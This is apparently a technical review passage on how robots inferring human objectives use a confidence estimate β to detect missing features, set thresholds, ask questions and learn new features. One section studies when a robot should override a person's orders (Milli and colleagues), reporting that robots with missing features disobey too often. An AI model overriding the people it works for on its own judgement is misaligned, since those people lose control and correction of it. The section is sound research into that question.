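Recent shared-control systems often still let the robot help only when it is confident, but they measure confidence differently. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses the *entropy* of the belief over intents, which is high when several intents seem equally probable and low when one dominates. The robot infers the intent from the operator's movements and gaze and takes more control as the entropy falls. This shortened retrieval times and paths compared with the baselines. However, entropy depends only on the normalised belief, so it has the weakness that Zurek and colleagues identified. In the example above, it would be close to zero in both rows of the table.

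*Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) combines a model that recognises surgical gestures with a confidence value from Bayesian inference, which a controller uses to adjust shared control of a da Vinci robot.

In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the robot creates its short list of possible intents using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together and proposes intents that make sense in the scene. If someone moves a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot, the model can infer that they want to pour the pasta into the pot even if the laptop is closer. The robot queries the model several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key press before the robot acts.

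In a study with 13 people and a real mobile robot, this system completed 88.9% of tasks, compared with 76.4% when people steered the robot unaided. An older method based on Bayesian inference over goals completed 45.0%, although Liu and colleagues used their own system to choose the skill for it. In separate tests, the system made more false predictions without the agreement check.

A list generated for each scene is less likely to omit the right intent, but it still can, and the robot can carry out only the skills in its library. Agreement also only compares the intents on the list, so if the right one is missing, several answers may agree on the same wrong one. The key press guards against this by letting the person reject the suggestion, but a pedestrian walking past a robot does not have that option.

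### What a late warning costs

When a robot moves among people, a late warning can cause a collision. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second when another driver enters early. Because the surrounding cars were waiting, a neural network had predicted that this driver would wait too. With a confidence estimate, the approaching car detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away. Without one, it detected the danger at 5.83 metres, less than 0.3 seconds away, and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

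Faster computation cannot remove the delay, because the robot has to wait for the person to do something informative. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the longest and shortest times a robot might need to learn a person's goal. In one simulation, a robot car turned left across the path of a driver who might go straight or turn. If the robot car started with no preference between the two and committed to a single prediction after about 0.33 seconds, it collided on average. If it kept both possibilities open for the longest time it might need to learn the driver's goal, it stayed 0.55 metres clear on average. It also got closer to its destination than a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

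Bajcsy's thesis applies the same analysis to detecting that a person is not following the robot's model at all. In a simulated bookstore, the shortest possible detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at one metre per second covers about one to three metres in that time, so the robot needs at least that much room in addition to its stopping distance.

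In shared control, the person notices the mistake at once and can steer against it. In the study by Zurek and colleagues, a late warning led to extra key presses, a less accurate path and sometimes a failed task. Their formula also errs on the safe side at first, because λ keeps β̂ low while $t$ is small. With the invented numbers above, β̂ cannot exceed 0.7 after one time step, so the person begins with full control and the robot gains a share only as β̂ rises. The same delay would be more serious with a real arm holding a hot drink, particularly if the person has limited strength or mobility to counteract it.

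## Setting the threshold and responding to low confidence

The designer must choose a threshold below which a confidence estimate counts as a warning. The robot then has to act on the warning while a person waits, and the best response depends on how often such warnings are correct.

### The flag rule

Bobu and colleagues have the robot raise a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every setting of the weights:

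$$\text{for all } \theta: \quad \arg\max_\beta\, b'(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon$$

The rule treats each θ separately, so a single hypothesis whose most probable β is at or above ε prevents a flag. In the earlier example with four trajectories and ε set to 0.5, choice A raises no flag because the most probable β under "table only" is 10. Choice C raises one because the most probable β is 0.1 under both hypotheses. Adding hypotheses makes the rule more lenient because each one might explain the input.

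For pushes, the robot compares β̂ with ε directly. If it computes a separate β̂ for each feature, it raises the flag when all of them are low.

Since β has no absolute meaning, Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated trajectories, such as the two perfect demonstrations described earlier. Those gave β values at opposite ends of the grid, so ε could be set almost anywhere between them. A real person's noisy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave a moderately high β, between those two values. A designer who calibrates only on perfect demonstrations may therefore set ε so high that ordinary human imprecision pushes β below it.

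The threshold also depends on how many inputs the robot pools. One good laptop demonstration gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1. An ε of 3 would suit single demonstrations but would wrongly flag the pooled set.

### Calibrating λ and ν

Learning from pushes involves two more constants. The first, λ, weights effort in the formula for β̂, and doubling it halves every β̂. Bobu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference if the designer uses the same λ in calibration and in use. The two curves that relate β̂ to $E$, the variable for whether a push is well explained, are fitted to recorded pushes, so doubling λ shrinks both toward zero by the same factor. For any given push, the ratio between the curves' heights stays the same, and so does the probability that $E = 1$. This is exact only if the fitted curves can stretch and shrink with the data. A fixed threshold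 ε would also have to be halved.

The second constant, ν, does not cancel. It sets how tightly the feature changes from poorly explained pushes cluster around zero:

$$g(\Delta\Phi) = \left(\frac{\nu}{\pi}\right)^{k/2} e^{-\nu\lVert\Delta\Phi\rVert^2}$$

The robot learns less from a push when $g$ is large, because $g$ is the density of the observed change assuming that none of the robot's features explains the push. If ν is close to zero, the model spreads this density so thinly that it is tiny everywhere. If ν is very large, the density is concentrated so close to zero that it is negligible for any real push. In both cases, the factor $w$ goes to 1 and the robot learns from every push as if it had no confidence estimate.

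In the earlier invented example, a push lowers the table feature by 0.5. The probability that the push is well explained is only 10%, and the ordinary rule would raise the table weight from 0 to 0.5.

| ν | New table weight |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.49 |

For a single feature, the protection is strongest at $\nu = 1/(2\,\Delta\Phi^2)$, which is 2 here. A suitable ν therefore depends on how much the features typically change when a push is poorly explained, which the designer can learn only from recordings. Bobu and colleagues tuned ν until the weights barely moved for recorded pushes with $E = 0$ and moved appropriately for those with $E = 1$. They had no way to automate this calibration and listed that as a limitation.

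### How often a flag is right

Even a well-calibrated flag can be wrong most of the time if missing features are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of inputs are poorly explained, and that the robot flags 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 inputs, the robot flags 45 of the 50 that are poorly explained and 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or about 32%, are right. The absence of a flag is far more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged inputs are poorly explained.

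Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than catching the last few real cases does. If the robot detected all 50 poorly explained inputs, that share would rise only to 34%. If it instead flagged 2% of well-explained inputs rather than 10%, the share would rise to 70%.

The same arithmetic affects the learning rule for pushes, which assumes that both kinds of push are equally common. If only 5% of pushes are poorly explained, the 10% probability in the example above should be 68%. With ν = 1, the robot should then raise the table weight to 0.43, but the rule raises it only to 0.11.

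Whether 5% is realistic depends on when people intervene. People have little reason to push a robot that has the right features and has learned their weights. As a robot learns everything it can represent, a growing share of the remaining corrections probably concerns things it can't represent.

Waiting for a second flag also increases certainty. If the errors were independent, two flags in a row would be right 81% of the time in this example. But someone who pushes clumsily once will probably do so again, so the real gain is smaller. Waiting also means the person has to make the same correction twice.

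### When a question is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the probability that a feature is missing, given the flag. Asking the person costs $c$, and teaching the feature costs a further $T$ if it is indeed missing. If the robot does not ask and learns as usual, a missing feature leads to a loss $L$, for example in repeated corrections. On average, asking costs $c + qT$ and not asking costs $qL$, so asking pays when

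$$q > \frac{c}{L - T}$$

This assumes that the person answers correctly and that the teaching works. If the burden of teaching is as great as the harm from leaving the problem uncorrected, no question is worth asking.

As an invented example, suppose a question takes 10 seconds and teaching a feature takes 180. If the robot lacks the feature and isn't taught it, the person will spend 300 seconds repeating the same correction over the coming weeks, plus 60 seconds undoing wrong changes if the robot learns from the input. If the robot discards an input it could have learned from, the person spends 20 seconds repeating it.

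| Response | Cost if a feature is missing | Cost if none is missing | Average at q = 32% | Average at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then teach if needed | 190 s | 10 s | 68 s | 19 s |
| Discard the input | 300 s | 20 s | 110 s | 34 s |
| Learn as usual | 360 s | 0 s | 116 s | 18 s |
| Start teaching at once | 180 s | 180 s | 180 s | 180 s |

Asking is the best response to a flag here, even though two flags in three are false. Before any flag, when $q$ is 5%, learning as usual is slightly better than asking, so the robot should not question every input. Starting the teaching without checking first would be worthwhile only if $q$ exceeded 50%.

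These costs also determine where ε belongs. If $\pi$ is the share of poorly explained inputs, the condition for asking becomes

$$\frac{P(\hat\beta \mid E=0)}{P(\hat\beta \mid E=1)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c}{L-T-c}$$

With the numbers above, the right side is about 1.1, so the robot should ask as soon as β̂ is slightly more typical of poorly explained inputs than of well-explained ones. If its response is to go straight to teaching, it should wait until the ratio reaches 19. The threshold ε can be high for a response that demands little effort, such as a question, but must be low for one that demands a lot, so a robot with two responses could reasonably have two thresholds.

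### Asking, discarding and learning in part

Bobu and colleagues match the response to the situation. If a person and a robot are moving an object together, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. If the robot is doing its own task near a person who occasionally corrects it, it may dismiss corrections it cannot explain. For shared control, Zurek and colleagues instead have the robot hand control back to the user. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) list asking for clarification, discarding the input, and learning in proportion to confidence as options after a detection, and consider any of them viable if the detection is correct.

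Learning in proportion to confidence needs no threshold. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how the loss grows with the size of the mistake. If the loss is proportional to the mistake, a partial update is never better than the better of full learning and no learning. If the loss is the squared error in the weight, which penalizes large mistakes disproportionately, the best update is the full one multiplied by the probability that the input is well explained. Partial learning also makes sense when another correction will soon follow, because the robot can complete the change later.

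After a demonstration, the robot can get a similar effect by planning with its whole belief. Bobu and colleagues propose minimising either the expected cost over all θ or the expected value of β times the cost. The second option favours the parts of the task the robot is surest about. With a linear cost, both amount to planning with averaged weights. After choice A in the four-trajectory example, the first option gives the table 81% of the total weight and the second 98%. After the unexplained choice C, both stay close to an even split, at 51% and 52%, so the robot carries on almost as if the person had done nothing.

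That outcome protects the weights but leaves the person with the problem they were trying to correct. Neither partial learning nor planning with the belief shows the person that the robot has not understood, but asking them a question at least does.

### Overriding a person who objects

A robot that discards a correction continues with a plan that a person has just tried to change. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should do this. In the paper's model, a person gives the robot an order at every step. The robot estimates the person's weights from the orders so far and may take a different action if it expects that action to serve the person better.

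The case for letting a robot sometimes disobey is that people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. Similarly, a robot that treats every push as an order also obeys accidental bumps. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and the person is imperfect, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior achieves more reward for the person than one that always obeys.

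But the proof depends on the robot having the right features, and a low β under every θ is evidence that it does not. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of too many features.

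They also propose a test for missing features. It relies on the fact that a robot planning with the maximum-likelihood weights will follow a person's first order whenever some θ makes that order the best choice. The robot starts with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If the actions differ more than occasionally, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

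The test resembles the flag rule but gives only a yes-or-no answer. When an order is best under some θ, its likelihood under that θ keeps rising with β, whereas an order that is best under no θ gives a finite β for every θ. The test does not tolerate small errors in a single order, so it needs a series of orders. Milli and colleagues could not say what simple property would serve the same purpose for a robot that plans with its full posterior. Their evidence comes from simulated people choosing among actions with random feature values, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

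Much of the disagreement disappears if the robot decides separately whether to obey a correction and whether to learn from it. Milli and colleagues are concerned with what the robot does next, whereas unintended learning comes from what it infers about the weights. When someone pushes the cup down and the robot has no height feature, it could follow the bent path $\mathbf{x}_D$ for the rest of the movement and leave its weights unchanged. The person would get a lower cup this time, and the robot would not learn a false preference about the laptop. In the experiments by Bobu and colleagues, an arm that learned nothing from a push would instead return to its original path once the person let go. When β is low, the robot has good reason not to generalise from a correction, but little reason to resist it unless complying would be dangerous.

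### Teaching the missing feature

Whether the robot obeys or discards a correction, the person will have to repeat it later unless the robot learns the missing feature. The robot could ask for full demonstrations and use a neural network to learn the objective from raw data such as joint and object positions, but that takes more varied demonstrations than people can usually give.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu and colleagues, the robot responds to β̂ falling below ε by requesting several *feature traces*, which are data about the feature itself. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels sufficient, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

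A trace contains no numerical labels, only an order: every state should have a higher feature value than the states after it. The robot trains a small neural network $\phi$ on pairs of states, with the probability that state $s$ ranks above state $s'$ given by

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with two options, and it tolerates traces that are not perfectly ordered. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the study, yields 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide more than 7,000 training examples. The robot also pairs the start points of different traces, and their end points, and trains the network to give each of these pairs a probability of one half, which puts all the traces on a common scale. If it is awkward to trace a feature from strongest to weakest, the person can rate the start and end of the trace.

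The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and updates the weights as usual. The push now changes a feature the robot has, so the robot can learn from it.

The researchers tested this with a seven-jointed arm and six features, using traces from someone who knew the method. They checked the learned features in 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace. With ten traces, the network reproduced most features well. It captured only the general shape of the hardest one, which penalised both colliding with two objects and passing between them. The network also picked up accidental correlations between the arm's position and its orientation, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other. An automatic method chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time.

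In the comparison with learning from demonstrations, the robot lacked one feature in each of three tasks. The neural network trained on demonstrations also had the known features and received more data (61 states per demonstration, compared with 39 per trace). Learning from feature traces still produced objectives closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and the resulting movements scored better (p = 0.0001).

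Twelve newcomers then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features' error was much closer to that of the experts' features than to an untrained network's. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features still led to better objectives than expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, the newcomers all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot out of irritation has to work out what bothered them and how to show it, and something like comfort may have no obvious trace. The experiments also tested only the teaching and not what triggers it, because the researchers chose the missing feature in advance.

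Trace quality matters most when the robot must learn all its features from traces. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. With expert traces, the method outperformed learning from demonstrations alone on objectives that combined two or three features. It used ten traces per feature and up to three demonstrations, while the competing method used up to 30 demonstrations. When all the features came from the newcomers' simulated traces, the advantage was no longer reliable. That comparison favored the competing method, which had expert demonstrations from a real arm. Even so, the result suggests that adding one missing feature to a sound list is safer than having a novice teach the entire list.

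### Missing, or present but badly learned

A faulty learned feature can look just like a missing one. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the same place. The feature may depend on that place rather than on the laptop. When someone moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, none of the robot's features respond, so β̂ is low. If the robot always responded to low β̂ by requesting a new feature, it would end up with one laptop feature for every position, and the growing number of near-duplicates would make accidental correlations more likely.

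Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the push itself to tell the two faults apart:

1. The robot measures the displacement Δ of each object since training.
2. When a push gives a low β̂, the robot shifts both the planned and the pushed path by Δ, so that they pass the object's old position in the same way as they passed the new one.
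3. It calculates the feature values along the shifted paths and finds, for each feature, the smallest push that would have had the same effect.
4. From this it computes a second confidence value, $\hat\beta_\Delta$. If this is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the moved object, and the robot moves the feature along with it. If it is low for all of them, the feature is missing and the robot asks the person to teach it.

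In their example, a simulated arm had learned one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, without knowing which feature belonged to which object. The laptop then moved, and a person pushed the arm away from its new position. Both features were zero along the planned and pushed paths, so the smallest push with the same effect was no push at all, and all of the person's effort looked wasted. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the pushed path, while the vase feature was zero on both. The push was an efficient way to cause that drop in the laptop feature, so $\hat\beta_\Delta$ was high for the laptop feature and low for the vase feature.

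This repair needs no input from the person beyond the push they have already given, whereas teaching a new feature takes about ten traces. The evidence is thin, though, because Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated the method in a single simulated scene and did not run a user study. The robot has to know which objects moved or try several displacements, and the designer must again tune the threshold for high confidence offline. If a push made for another reason happened to fit the shifted laptop feature, the robot would move that feature when it should have asked for a new one.

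The method handles features that are correct but in the wrong place. It does not help when a feature is wrong because the original traces were too few or too similar. Lourenço and colleagues leave that case to future work, though Bobu and Peng had argued that the robot should request more data on the existing feature. Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for more demonstrations when a feature is sound but underspecified.

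### Letting a language model propose the feature

Feature traces take time because the robot starts with no information about what the person might care about. Language models contain a great deal of such information, and several recent systems use them to guess. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) gives a language model a task description and a change in the person's behaviour, and asks which unstated preference could explain the change. Peng, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alternates between using a language model to propose features needed to explain the demonstrations and using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to assign their weights. The method can detect and define a missing feature without further human input, so the person provides only a few demonstrations.

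The most recent of these systems, in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, starts from a complaint in words. Its language model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint and adds a new one if they do not. It then checks whether any feature is too narrow and should be broadened, and finally removes features that seem irrelevant. The person provides one sentence per correction, plus demonstrations from which the robot learns the weights.

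The paper compares this with the method of Peng and colleagues, which only adds features, on small navigation tasks. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. The add-only method scored 1 when the only fault was a missing feature, but 0.59 when a feature was too narrow. An irrelevant feature alone lowered its score only to 0.95, but it scored 0.59 when the robot needed to add one feature and remove another.

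These results qualify the advice of Milli and colleagues to include too many features rather than too few. In their simulations, the features varied independently and the person kept giving orders, so the robot had time to learn that some features did not matter. A robot arm learns from a few demonstrations in which many quantities change together, so it can assign an extra feature weight that belongs to another.

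The language model's check for sufficiency relies on what the person says, so it works only if the person has noticed the problem and put it into words, and it returns only a yes or a no. The confidence estimate relies on what the person does, so it works even with a silent push, but it doesn't indicate what is missing. A robot could combine them by asking "What did I get wrong?" when β̂ is low and passing the answer to a language model. This would reduce the teaching effort $T$ from ten traces to a sentence, which makes more questions worth asking. Recomputing β̂ for the original push with the new feature included would then be a quick first check. If β̂ stays low, the proposed feature is probably wrong. A rise in β̂ is weaker evidence that the feature is right, because a feature that only correlates with the right one can raise β̂ too.

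## False alarms and misses: noise, wrong models of people and correlated features

A robot that relies on a confidence estimate, β, can raise false alarms or miss problems. A false alarm occurs when β is low although the robot has every feature the person cares about, which wastes people's time. A miss occurs when β is high although a feature is missing. The robot then learns a wrong objective without warning and is no better off than if it had never estimated β.

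### Clumsy input

In the example with four trajectories, a person chose C to keep the cup away from their body, and the robot's confidence fell sharply. If the person instead cared only about the table and produced C by accident because the arm was stiff, the robot would end up with exactly the same belief. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on a trajectory only through its feature values, so it doesn't account for why the person moved the arm that way.

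To compare the two explanations directly, the robot would need the probability of C under each. It can calculate that a careless person who cares only about the table chooses C 17% of the time at β = 1, but not how often a person with an unknown concern would choose C, because that depends on the feature missing from its model.

More demonstrations can separate the two cases if the person's mistakes are random. The table below extends the invented example to ten demonstrations. The first row shows what the careless person would typically do, and the second shows what the person protecting their body would do.

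| Choices in ten demonstrations | Probability of "table only" | Most probable β under "table only" |
|---|---|---|
| A four times, B once, C twice, D three times | 78% | 1 |
| C ten times | 52% | 0.1 |

Random mistakes go in different directions, so the robot can still detect the preference for the table. The missing feature shifts every choice in the same direction, so the robot becomes more certain that neither hypothesis fits.

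Bobu and Peng note that this confusion between clumsiness and a missing feature often arises with inexperienced users. Practice with the arm can help. If β rises as a person practises, clumsiness is the more likely explanation, because practice would not fix a missing feature. Most models of human behaviour assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning.

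### A feature that people demonstrate differently

In another condition of the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to keep the robot's hand close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, which adds up the hand's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path drops the hand at once and then moves it along just above the table. Most participants instead lowered the hand gradually, a smoother and more natural movement.

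The difference in cost can be large. In an invented example, a path has 21 points and the cup starts 60 cm above the table. If the person lowers the cup evenly, its distances from the table add up to 6.3 metres. If it reaches the table in three steps, they add up to 1.2 metres. A sensible demonstration therefore has about five times the cost of the robot's optimum.

In the one demonstration the paper shows in detail, the robot favoured several weight vectors that emphasised the table, but none stood out clearly. One likely reason is that the efficiency feature rewards steady movement, so a mixture of efficiency and table distance also fits a gradual descent. Given all 12 demonstrations, the robot assigned a high probability to the correct weights, with a reasonably high β.

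Pooling the demonstrations made it possible to identify the weights, but a robot that planned with those weights alone would still plunge the cup toward the table, which most participants did not do. The participants' idea of staying close to the table differed from the designer's formula, so the mismatch was not exactly due to clumsiness. A designer who sees moderate confidence in many people's demonstrations of the same feature should therefore check the formula as well as the people.

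### Mistakes that repeat

Bobu and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong Boltzmann model. The robot interprets behaviour using both its features and its model of how people choose, so a low β does not show which one failed. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Armstrong and Mindermann proved a related limit in 2018. A learner cannot recover both a person's reward and their way of making decisions from a single data set, even if it prefers the simplest combined explanation.

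The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent, but people repeat theirs. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because past choices do not affect its predictions.

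In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. This was true in all three kitchen layouts, even though the reward was known and so no feature was missing. A robot that estimated β from such behaviour could easily raise a false alarm, treating its objective as wrong when only its model of the players was.

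Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a whole *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, instead of a single trajectory:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ collects. The model assigns higher probability to better policies, but once a person has shown a habit, it predicts that they will keep it. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted their behavior nearly as well as a network trained to imitate a large set of recorded games.

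In the extreme case where each person settles on one of the four trajectories and always repeats it, ten choices of C carry no more information than one. The robot would then assign about 60% probability to β = 0.1, compared with 98% if it treated the choices as independent. Treating repeated choices as correlated protects against false alarms from habits, but it also makes a missing feature harder to detect, because someone protecting their body repeats the same choice too. Changing the scene helps distinguish the two. If the person moves to the other side of the table, the path that avoids their body changes, while a fixed habit stays the same.

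A person may also look irrational because they know something that is not in the robot's data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may act on an observation that nobody recorded. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. For a robot arm, the missing observation might be a wet patch on the table that the camera does not show.

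The robot can also be wrong about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that does not account for this concludes that the shopper values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes were available, and the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward. Someone who cannot reach across a table may guide the robot's arm along a poor path because they cannot manage a better one, and the robot's confidence then falls without good reason.

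*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function of the state, $\beta(s)$, so the model can represent a person who is precise above the table and careless near the cupboard. A robot looking for missing features could use this to find where in the task its explanation fails, but not why.

### How far a wrong model distorts the inferred reward

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a discouraging and an encouraging result on this question.

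In tasks with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model of human behaviour, there is a true pattern of behaviour that is almost identical to the model but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. In the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data set, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result gives an upper limit on the average error:

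$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\hat\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ differ from those of the assumed model $\hat\pi$, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The limit shrinks in proportion to this average as the model improves. It holds only if the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly that function curves. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

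To test the result, Hong and colleagues simulated people who planned short-sightedly, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model of the players from near-perfect play toward their real behaviour, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

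Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank behaviours in opposite ways. They instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, nearly opposite rewards can lead to nearly identical behaviour under the Boltzmann model. For example, a very weak preference and its opposite both produce almost random choices. A robot that infers β would at least report low confidence in that case.

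Their results on specific parameters are more troubling. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how strongly a person discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already found this weakness in all the standard models, though the Boltzmann model is more robust to many other errors than a model of perfect behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the weakness should affect most behavioural models. A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This assumes that the learner sees the person's exact choice probabilities, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that a wrong β can mislead a robot that has seen only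 a few choices.

The two groups disagree partly because Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among a very wide range of rewards, whereas Hong and colleagues measure typical errors in tasks with a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the set still contains the true reward. A robot with three features has a very restricted set, which may protect it from these errors but also makes a missing feature more likely.

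A more hopeful recent result depends on the same condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when experts are slightly mistaken about their objective, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The proof assumes that some reward in the learner's set, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every setting.

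A wrong model of people can also make a robot confidently wrong. Skalse and Abate analyse cases where some reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly under the wrong model. The fit is then perfect, so β does not reveal the error. In a simple example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a grid world goes to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward is not much better, even if it is. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed the robot's inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the robot knew what kind of irrationality to expect, the irrationality sometimes improved its inference.

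### Known features that change with the missing one

A missing feature lowers β only if the person's behaviour looks poor in terms of the known features. Bobu and colleagues found a case where a missing feature did not lower β. They asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their own body, and the robot had no feature for this. The person was in a different position than in the earlier body condition, and some of the paths that avoided the body now also kept well away from the laptop.

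In one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred a high β and put all the weight on avoiding the laptop, so it was confident in an objective the person had not been trying to teach. Other participants took the shortest path around their body and ignored the laptop. In one such demonstration, the robot spread its belief evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The same instruction therefore led to either a miss or a correct warning, depending on which path the person took.

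With all 12 demonstrations, the laptop hypothesis was somewhat more probable than the others, but β was lower than in the condition where people really were avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot can reach low confidence if enough demonstrations lack the correlation.

However, a single pooled β can hide the problem. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,500 sampled trajectories avoid the laptop, ten of 12 people avoid it on purpose, and the best grid value of β is 3. If eight people instead avoid the laptop by accident and four pass over it, the best grid value is still 3, with more than 99.9% of the probability. The robot would have to look at the individual demonstrations, and even then it might mistake the four people who pass over the laptop for careless people.

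A demonstration in a changed scene is much more informative than another in the original scene. In the same example, one path that happens to avoid the laptop makes β = 10 about 15 times more probable relative to near-random behaviour. If somebody then moves the laptop to the other side and the person's next path passes over it, β = 10 becomes almost 1,500 times less probable, which outweighs two demonstrations from the original scene. Ngui and colleagues' proposal to move objects while the robot repeats its motion uses the same effect. A new arrangement of objects also tests a newly added feature better than the original scene, where a merely correlated feature can pass.

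### More features, more ways to explain anything

Giving the robot many more features, or letting a neural network represent the objective, makes a missing feature less likely but also harder to detect. Bobu and Peng call this problem *feature confusion*, in which the robot lacks what the person cares about but its representation can explain the input anyway.

An idealised calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a demonstration is exactly average on every feature, the robot compares it with 20 random alternatives scattered evenly around that average, and each weight may be positive or negative. Wendel's theorem, a result in geometric probability, gives the chance that some set of weights makes the demonstration better than all 20 alternatives. The last column gives the chance that a single set of weights does this for two such demonstrations in unrelated scenes.

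| Number of features | One demonstration | Two demonstrations in different scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 15 | 99% | 5% |

With 15 features, the robot can almost always find an objective under which the person's demonstration looks optimal, so β is high whatever the person intended. The second demonstration helps because the same weights must fit both. Repeating the first demonstration in the same scene would not help, because it adds no new comparisons.

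Real features are often correlated, so 15 of them usually give less freedom than this. But a robot compares a demonstration with many more than 20 alternatives, and a high β requires only that the demonstration be close to the best. The numbers therefore illustrate the trend but do not predict how often a real robot would miss a problem.

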